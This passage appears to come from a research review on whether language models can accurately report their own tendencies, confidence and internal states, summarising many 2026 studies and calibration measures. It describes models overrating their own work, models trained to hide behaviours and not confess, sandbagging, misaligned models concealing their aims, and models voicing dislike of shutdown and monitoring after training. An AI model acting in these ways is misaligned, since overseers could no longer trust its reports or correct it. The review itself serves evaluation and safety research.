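| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three behaviours was 0.40, close to what psychologists find for people's intentions. Including implicit bias lowered it to 0.25. Big Five scores were almost useless for predicting behaviour on the same tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three.

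For sycophancy, the models' self-descriptions stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour did not. A questionnaire that is still in the conversation works like a mild instruction, because a model that has just considered a policy tends to follow it. A developer could use this effect to steer a model, but a statement that influences the behaviour it describes does not predict what the model will do in other conversations.

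When tested for implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias made more stereotyped associations. Because this inverse relationship held across conversations, someone who knew about it could use a model's stated intention to predict its bias, but anyone who took the statement at face value would pick the wrong setting.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across conversations when the researchers pooled all four tasks. Qwen 235B's link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

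The results of Contreras and of Kocielnik and colleagues are compatible. Contreras compared models with one another and asked every question in a fresh conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under different settings, and their strong results came mostly from shared conversations. When a developer interviews a model before release and then deploys it to users, the interview and the later use are separate conversations, and the link disappeared for most models under that condition.

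### Predictions that would fit any model

A model's self-description may predict its behaviour without containing anything specific to that model. The model could describe how AI assistants usually behave and be roughly right about itself, much as a person could correctly predict that they will be sleepy at 3 a.m. just by knowing that most people are.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it would drop a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the measured rates across conditions.

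| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in predicting its behaviour. After models had seen the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35 with a model's behaviour, and the average of their actual behaviour correlated at 0.53.

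Naming the model did change the answers in one way. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates from a description that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pressure 0 percent of the time in every subject, so its predictions do not show in which subjects it is most likely to give in.

Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better, although the comparison used four of the nine test sets and could have missed a small improvement. The models may also have some self-knowledge. Predictions from the exact questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' behaviour. They caution that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

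These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which Llama predicted features of its own answers better than GPT-4o did. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two tasks differ in kind. A feature of one answer can be present in the computation that produces that answer, so training can teach a model to report it, but no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict the rates, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

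### Ratings of ability

In one of Blandfort and Pawar's test sets, each model predicted its share of correct answers in different academic subjects. When models saw only a description, their predictions correlated with their real scores at 0.06. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.43. Predictions about AI agents in general did almost as well, at 0.40, and other models' real scores did far better, at 0.83. Models find largely the same subjects difficult, so anyone with other models' results can predict a new model's weak subjects without asking it.

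Ratings of single tasks are more useful. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task and had them rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Besides confidence, the models rated their effort, understanding and ability, how pleasant the task was, its relevance to their goals, and their self-esteem. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones.

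Effort and ability ratings usually matched or beat confidence. On standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, and that pick can never be worse than confidence. But effort was the best rating most often, and adding it to confidence improved predictions. Pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals contributed little.

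Models' ratings of their own ability and confidence were almost always too high for how well they performed. Effort ratings were less optimistic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that effort ratings come from introspection, since a model could learn from text which kinds of problem people find hard. But larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which a fixed judgement of difficulty wouldn't explain.

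The ratings also helped some models decide when not to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2 percent of a hard set right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2 percent of the questions it answered. This rose to 35.2 percent when it first considered its confidence, 39.4 percent when it considered effort, and 41.5 percent when it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4 to at most 53.2 percent. Its ratings were informative, but it made little use of them when deciding whether to decline.

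None of these ratings concerns introspection itself. The closest to a general self-rating of that ability comes from *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate from 1 to 5 how well statements about their self-knowledge apply to them. It also measured whether a model could list the facts it had used to solve a problem, and whether its confidence matched its accuracy. But the benchmark averages the questionnaire score with the two measured scores into one metacognition score. This counts a model's opinion of itself as part of its measured ability, when the interesting question is whether the two agree.

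No published study appears to compare what models say about their ability to introspect with how well they do it. A researcher could easily test this by asking a model how often it would notice an injected concept and how often it would report one that wasn't there, then measuring both rates. Testing a single model would be enough to show that it overrates itself, for example if it predicted a detection rate of 50 percent and achieved 20 percent. Finding out whether models that claim more also detect more would take dozens of models, as the wide interval for verbosity shows.

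### Trained denials and claims

Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's general claims about itself may show only which answers the training rewarded. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model first had to say what creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment. After responding to that prompt, it had to describe the quality of its thinking and rate it on 16 scales. GPT-5.1 gave a denial in 5 percent of conversations at the first question and 85 percent at the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 50 percent, while models in the Qwen 3.5 family gave denials 82 to 95 percent of the time at both questions.

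DeTure, an independent researcher, argues that training a model to deny preferences it displays makes all its self-reports less trustworthy. The data don't establish that the denials are false. A model that names a writing prompt when asked has followed a request, and there is no independent record of whether it enjoys anything. A model could also claim preferences and deny experience without contradicting itself, because these are different questions. But the large differences between models suggest that a denial depends heavily on who trained the model and on the wording of the question.

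Training can also lead models to make new claims about themselves. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), researchers trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models began to express sadness about being shut down and dislike of having their reasoning monitored, neither of which appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

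Neither result shows whether such training changes what a model can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closer. The researchers used about 1,000 pairs of answers to train five models to prefer affirming that they have inner states, or something that plays the same role, over standard denials, and then ran the concept injection test. Training the models to affirm "something that plays the same role" widened the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate in all five at a moderate injection strength, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training them merely to sound emotional raised false alarms steeply, and training them to hedge had no effect.

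So the claims a model learns to make about itself can affect its measured accuracy. The training may only have lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection, without helping it detect more of them. The same may have happened when the researchers removed the component of Gemma's activations associated with refusal.

Evidence from inside Gemma also suggests that the model had the ability to detect changes in its inner states before the refusal component was removed. Detection depended most on the same part of layer 45 before and after the removal. A model's statement that it has no inner states to report is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect changes in them.

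Over-reporting and under-reporting may also need separate checks, because a model that passes a test for one may still do the other. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapts scales that clinical psychologists use to spot people who exaggerate or hide their symptoms. Among models, scores for over-reporting and under-reporting were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10 between two of the main scales.

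### Whether a model has a lasting character to describe

All this assumes that a model has stable traits to describe. A critic could reply that a language model has no lasting self, only a character that varies with the prompt, so a questionnaire measures whichever character the prompt produced. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) supports this objection. It found that models' scores varied widely when researchers repeated or reworded the questions, and it proposes that models have shifting distributions of traits rather than fixed traits.

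More recent studies find much more stable scores. The 25 models' scores on Contreras's questionnaire correlated at 0.965 or higher across repeated runs. *PTCBENCH* (2026) also found that personality scores hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions.

However, this stability is much weaker evidence for a model than for a person. If a person gives the same answers a month apart, something about them has lasted through a month of other experiences. A model asked the same question in a fresh conversation starts from the same parameters and the same text, so it assigns the same probabilities to its answers, and only the random choice of tokens differs. Averaging over many runs removes most of that randomness, so the averages would be stable whether or not the answers described the model accurately.

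Changing the context is a better test, and the scores are less stable under it. When Contreras replaced direct questions with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' rankings in the two formats were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). *PTCBENCH* reports that imagined locations and events shifted models' scores, most of all in agent systems, which organise models to carry out tasks. In AutoGen, one such system, conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

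A model's self-description can also stay stable while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers assigned models characters with different levels of attention difficulties and held long conversations with them. The models' self-ratings barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but observer ratings showed the assigned behaviour fading, which self-ratings alone would not have revealed.

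The behaviour of models does have a lasting part that differs from one model to another. Blandfort and Pawar estimated its size for each set of tests:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for academic ability, 0.10 for exploiting loopholes in tasks, and 0.97 for following company policies while acting as an agent. These figures are upper limits and depend on which models are compared, but they suggest that the models had distinct tendencies and mostly failed to report them.

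The objection is therefore stronger for some tendencies than for others. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, settings that made a model more biased in one arrangement also did so in the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for sycophancy there was almost no correlation (−0.02). One model could still be more sycophantic than another on average, but a statement such as "I don't give in to pressure" is too vague to test unless it specifies the circumstances. A developer who wants to rely on such a statement would have to ask for it and check it with the system prompt and tools the model will have in use.

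## Awareness: is a model more confident when it is right?

A confidence rating is about a single answer, so it is easier to check than a statement such as "I don't give in to pressure". Most research on language models' confidence uses factual questions, whose correct answers are known.

### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can be good in two ways, and a model may have one without the other. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes two imaginary models:

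- Model A states 90 percent confidence in every answer and is right 90 percent of the time.
- Model B states 95 percent confidence when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong, and it is right 80 percent of the time.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that level of confidence. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use its ratings to decide which answers to trust, because it gives right and wrong answers the same 90 percent. Model B is overconfident, with an average confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent. But a reader who notices that its right answers are rated 95 and its wrong ones 60 can use the ratings to tell them apart.

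Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. Researchers who study heartbeat perception call this awareness. Model B has perfect resolution, and Model A has none.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

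ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Model A's error is 0 and Model B's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60, or 16 percentage points, so a developer who chose by this measure would pick Model A, whose ratings are useless. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which someone who states 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent in every wrong one has perfect resolution but terrible calibration.

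Poor calibration is easier to fix than a lack of awareness. A developer with a record of Model B's past answers could replace its ratings of 95 with 100 and its ratings of 60 with 0. This wouldn't help with Model A, because its ratings are all the same. The fix depends on the record, though, and may fail on a different kind of question.

### Scoring resolution

Psychologists call a judgement about the world "type 1" and a judgement about whether that first judgement is right "type 2". A type-2 ROC curve shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and rates its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low.

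| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 4 |
| Medium | 24 | 8 |
| Low | 8 | 8 |

A reader who accepts only high-confidence answers accepts 60 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Accepting medium confidence as well raises these shares to 90 and 60 percent, and accepting everything raises both to 100. The curve joins these points, with the share of right answers on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis, and the area under it, the AUROC, is 0.74.

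This AUROC partly reflects how easy the questions were. A model that judges film reviews might answer "positive" when its internal evidence falls above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The further the evidence lies from the threshold, the more confident the model should be. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d', a model with a d' of 1 and no leaning towards either answer would have an AUROC of about 0.66, even if its confidence made full use of the evidence. With a d' of 3, full use of the evidence would give 0.90. An AUROC of 0.75 would therefore be impressive at a d' of 1 but poor at a d' of 3.

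Meta-d' corrects for this. Researchers first calculate d' from the answers alone. They then work out the pattern of confidence ratings a faultless observer would give at each possible value of d', given the same bias towards one answer. The value that best fits the actual ratings is meta-d'. Dividing it by d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers and 0 if it reflects none. For the people who tried to recognise recordings of their own hearts, the ratio calculated from the averages is about 0.4.

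Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a passage was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used much of the available evidence but never all of it.

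AUROC would have been a poor measure of these differences because it was closely correlated with d' across the nine combinations of model and task (rank correlation 0.9). It ranked DeepSeek on film reviews above Mistral on speech and writing, while the M-ratio ranked them in the opposite order.

### Why open questions need another measure

Meta-d' requires two kinds of trial and two possible responses. An open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has neither, since the model can name anyone and there is no version of the question with the signal absent. Researchers can still apply the method by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of trial, and high and low confidence as the two responses. But then d' and meta-d' come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and Cacioli shows that this keeps their ratio close to 1. In his data, the remaining differences between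 models almost entirely reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones.

Another experiment showed by accident how fragile the forced ratio is. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, put the same 3,000 questions to Llama 3 8B twice, storing the model's parameters at a different numerical precision each time. Arts questions moved from last to first of four subjects when ranked by M-ratio, and the correlation between the two M-ratio rankings was 0.00. The AUROC ranking did not change.

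For open questions, Cacioli instead uses normalised metacognitive information, which is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information = (H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)) / H(correct)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probability p of being right, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and is 0 when the outcome is certain.

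For the model in the table, p is 0.8 without the confidence ratings, so the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. It falls to 0.391 bits for high-confidence answers, because 48 of those 52 are right. It is 0.811 bits for medium-confidence answers and 1 bit for low-confidence answers. The average, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.623 bits, so knowing the confidence ratings removes 14 percent of the uncertainty. The figure would be 0 percent for Model A and 100 percent for Model B.

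Small samples produce some apparent information by chance, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracts the average information that remains. The measure also ignores direction, so a model that was always more confident when wrong would score as well as Model B. Readers therefore need the AUROC too.

Researchers don't need this substitute when they ask a model whether a concept was injected. There are two kinds of run, injected and sham, and two answers, yes and no. They could therefore apply meta-d' to introspection itself, to estimate how much of the evidence behind the model's "yes" or "no" also informs its confidence.

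### Four small models and a corrected result

Cacioli applied the information measure to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. He used token-level confidence, the average log probability of the tokens in a model's answer, rather than asking the models how confident they were. The table shows the results at a temperature of 1, as corrected in July 2026. All columns but the last refer to the TriviaQA question set.

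| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information | Information on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48% | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58% | 0.83 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56% | 0.79 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 63% | 0.76 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how much information their confidence carried about whether their answers were right. This finding disappeared after a marking error was corrected. The marking program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. It had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's. Better marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points and moved it from first to third for information. The rank correlation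 between accuracy and information is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, but four models are too few for either figure to support a general rule.

The marking is still imperfect, since about 18 percent of the answers the new program rejects are correct. The abstract still describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both question sets, although Mistral scores lower on Natural Questions in the corrected table. Awareness scores depend on knowing which answers were right, so careless marking can change how models rank even when their confidence is measured correctly.

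The effect of temperature remained after the correction. Accuracy fell in all four models as temperature rose. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, information changed by no more than 0.027 in three of them, so they made more mistakes without becoming worse at separating mistakes from correct answers. In the fourth, the base version of Llama, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy each model would gain by answering only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Accuracy would rise from 47.8 to 74.0 percent for the base Llama, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent for Llama Instruct, and from 62.7 to 80.1 percent for Gemma. Ranking the four models by gain gave the same order as ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, and a model that starts with lower accuracy has more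 room to improve. Even so, Gemma achieved only 47 percent of its largest possible gain, compared with 55 and 59 percent for the two Llamas.

### What a stated percentage contains

Chatbot users see the confidence a model states, not its token probabilities, and the stated numbers are crude. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings. None used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

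Changing the scale did not make the models spread their ratings out. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings bunched even more tightly near the top. With an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21 percent of a model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range, and most were still multiples of five. The ratings therefore partly reflect a habit of writing certain numbers rather than a judgement about the answer.

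Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which raised the M-ratio of every model they tested, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The evidence for this advice is weaker. Their questions had more than two possible answers, and they calculated both d' and meta-d' from confidence and correctness, a method Cacioli rejects. Their figures for Gemini are also inconsistent. Gemini was right on 79 percent of the answers it rated 100 and on 78 percent of all its answers. If both percentages come from the same set of answers, its AUROC can't exceed about 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79.

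*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state almost complete confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also finds that the spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better. For larger models the comparison is less clear. Stated confidence works better in some studies and token-level confidence in others, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

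Stated confidence and token-level confidence may also measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token-level confidence predicted the decision only about as well as it predicted correctness. The pattern appeared in four models that answer directly and four that reason first. A stated confidence of 90 percent may therefore reflect a model's willingness to give the answer more than the probability that the answer is right.

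*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out two accounts of how a model arrives at the confidence it states. The model could restate its token probabilities, or it could separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. Research summarised in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* favours the second account. It found that models computed a confidence signal while answering, stored it at tokens next to the answer and retrieved it when asked. The stored signal explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

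This would be a kind of access, because the stated confidence depends on an earlier internal state. But that state could accurately reflect how willing the model is to stand by an answer without being a good guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

### Frontier models on questions about the world

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.75, and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66.

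Newer models often had higher scores, but for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 80 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 corrected 35 percent of these errors and was 7.9 points less confident on the rest, so it had become better at expressing doubt about its mistakes. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83 percent of the confident errors of Gemma 3 27B, but its confidence on the rest hardly changed. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 to 0.771 for Gemma 4, mostly because the newer model made fewer confident mistakes.

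Awareness can't be scored when a model makes no mistakes, because the score compares the model's confidence on right and wrong answers. In a test of medical reasoning described in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and the smaller GPT-5 nano 0.644, but GPT-5.5 got all 108 questions right and so had no score. Researchers who want to measure awareness in the strongest models need questions that those models get wrong.

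Open problems in mathematics meet that requirement. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success and then tried to solve it. For the 87 conjectures that turned out to be clear and still open, its predicted success rate was 62 percent and its actual rate was 10 percent, or nine conjectures.

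The model's calibration was very poor. Its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.351, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent and about 0.09 for always saying 10 percent. Its resolution was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 percent or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use its ratings to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. With only nine successes, however, the AUROC estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91, and the estimate is even less certain because several of the solved problems shared a method of proof.

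Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) reports both errors in coding agents' scores for their own finished work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that earned less than 50 on hidden tests, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. On one large task, both models recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70 percent, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

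The same stated number can also mean different things from different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit by the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) gave models 102 chart-reading questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98, but they were right 97 and 84 percent of the time, respectively. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence still differed reliably between models, so a rating was better evidence of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right.

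### Whether good confidence requires self-knowledge

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats calibration as a form of introspection because a model that states its chance of being right is describing its own expected behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that confidence can follow correctness without any introspection, since the evidence that decides the answer may also set the confidence. More simply, a model can have good resolution without using any information about itself if it lowers its confidence on questions that look hard to any reader, such as one about an obscure medieval bishop.

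Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' judgements about what they can answer reflect their own abilities or only how hard the questions are in general. They asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then compared the models in pairs. If the judgements reflect each model's own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't. The advantage was rarely larger than the two models' overall accuracy would predict. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it. Claude's judgements about itself fit Gemini's results as well as they fit its own.

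Mathematics was an apparent exception, but the researchers noticed that reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Attempting the problem is a sensible way to find out, but it tests the ability instead of reporting on it.

This study is limited as evidence about awareness because its models gave yes-or-no judgements rather than graded ones, many of them before attempting an answer, when they had less information. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that read only surface features of the models' written reasoning predicted success better than their final judgements, so the reasoning contained information that the judgements didn't reflect. Still, the result fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that asking models about themselves gave no advantage in predicting their behaviour. An AUROC of 0.8 on exam questions may reflect a model's ability to assess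 the questions rather than awareness of its own abilities.

### Confidence in reports about internal states

Ferrara asked eight models whether their own computation had changed, and then how sure they were. No model's answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs, but Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings did to some extent. In every run that gave a readable answer (94 altered and 96 sham), Qwen2.5-7B said that nothing had changed. Its average confidence was 0.620 after an alteration and 0.858 after a sham, and the AUROC was 0.647.

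The 0.647 seems to measure awareness, since it compares confidence in right and wrong reports, but it also measures accuracy if confidence is treated as a graded signal, with low confidence as a hint that something changed. Qwen always said "no change", so it was right on every sham run and wrong on every altered run. Comparing right and wrong reports is therefore the same as comparing sham and altered runs. Ferrara calculated the figure both ways and got the same number.

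Confidence is a weak signal for detecting alterations. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an AUROC of 0.647 corresponds to a d' of about 0.53. A developer who set a confidence threshold that raised false alarms on 10 percent of sham runs would catch about 23 percent of the alterations.

The result also doesn't show that Qwen's drop in confidence was specific to this report. Altering a model's activations might lower its confidence in everything it says, just as injection made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say "yes" to any question. By Ferrara's measure, the alteration disturbed Qwen's next-token predictions about four times as much as Mistral's, and Mistral's confidence showed no effect, but two models are too few to settle the question. A better test would be to ask an altered model how confident it is that Paris is in France, and see whether that confidence falls too.

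Only Qwen showed the effect clearly. GLM-4-9B's confidence separated right from wrong reports with an AUROC of 0.587. Qwen and GLM had the two highest of eight estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for testing eight models. Qwen's result is about four standard errors above chance and would remain significant after a correction, while GLM's would be borderline. Both results may be less certain than they look, because Ferrara's margins of error treat every report as an independent observation, even though the 96 runs of each kind used only 24 benchmark questions, four times each.

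Awareness and accuracy overlap in any model that answers a yes-or-no question about an alteration, including Qwen. A "no" is right on a sham run and wrong on an altered one, so confidence in the "no" answers can separate right from wrong only by separating sham from altered runs. The same is true of the "yes" answers. Meta-d' adds a comparison with the answers themselves, which shows whether confidence carries as much evidence as the choice between yes and no. This comparison can't be made for Qwen because it never varies its answer, so its d' is 0 and the ratio of meta-d' to d' is undefined.

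A model's AUROC can also be above chance when its confidence does not distinguish the injections it missed from the sham runs it correctly rejected. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 4.1 detects 20 of 100 injections and gives no false alarms in 100 sham runs. Suppose it is always more confident in a "yes" than in a "no". Because every "yes" is right, its AUROC would be 0.58 even if it gave every "no" the same confidence. To avoid this problem, experimenters would have to report awareness separately for each answer and choose injection strengths that produce both misses and false alarms.

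### Why awareness of facts may not carry over

Almost all published evidence on awareness in language models concerns answers about the world, and is a poor basis for predicting awareness of internal states. Even among factual tests, a model that is more confident when it is right on one test may not be on another. Cacioli compared the AUROCs of 20 models in the atlas with their AUROCs on a separate set of questions, where the models decided after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The rank correlation was 0.00. Awareness does not always carry over between tests in people either. It carried over from heartbeat to breathing in one study, but not between two heartbeat tests in another.

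A model's training text also contains many signs of which subjects people find difficult. Moran and Whiting found that models share a sense of difficulty, which may come from these signs. But no text describes which changes in its own activations a particular model tends to miss. A model that lowers its confidence on obscure history questions could therefore be equally sure of every report about itself, including the wrong ones.

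## Reports about a model's own tendencies and aims, and whether it is honest

An injected concept disappears when the experimenter stops injecting it, but developers who argue that a model is safe usually worry about lasting tendencies, such as writing insecure code, hidden loyalty to a government, or sandbagging (doing badly on tests on purpose). These tendencies persist across conversations and can be hard to find. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) point out in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that a model may misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare string of characters or touches on one topic, and no fixed set of tests can cover every prompt. If a model could describe what it had learned, developers would not have to search for these tendencies.

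Hidden aims are the most serious case. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers don't want. The most dangerous of these may need to know their own aim in many contexts to follow one strategy across separate conversations without getting caught. Such a model could report its aim but would have a reason to hide it.

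### Training in a behaviour and asking about it

To check a model's report about a tendency, researchers need a model whose tendencies they already know, so they train a known tendency into one. Betley and colleagues (2025) started this line of work. They trained models on examples of insecure code or risky decisions that never described the pattern, and found that the models could still describe it. One trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." In later work, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, call this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report their tendencies, and Kutsyk and Zieliński cite evidence that it is much weaker for behaviours that appear only after a narrow trigger.

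The largest public collection of known cases is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 example conversations mixed with ordinary ones or 40,000 documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown that behaviour. Because the models often confessed readily when asked, the researchers then trained them not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models that seldom confess.

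Even without such training, a model can follow a rule and fail to report it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. Training raised the share of dishes for which it avoided all five from 4 to about 90 percent. When asked what a traditional chef would use that the model would avoid, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five ingredients on average, and the trained models named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

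This doesn't show that the models had no knowledge of the rule. Training had also made them less likely to mention these ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use, so it may have suppressed the words themselves. The model's answers were a more accurate guide when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use. They predicted its recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

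The untrained model made the opposite mistake. Agarwal falsely told it that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, and in 65 percent of its answers it named at least one of the five as something it avoided. A question that presupposes a hidden rule can lead a model to report one it doesn't have.

### Self-ratings of misaligned models

A model trained on one kind of bad output, such as insecure code, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In two studies from 2026, researchers asked such models to judge themselves and reached different conclusions.

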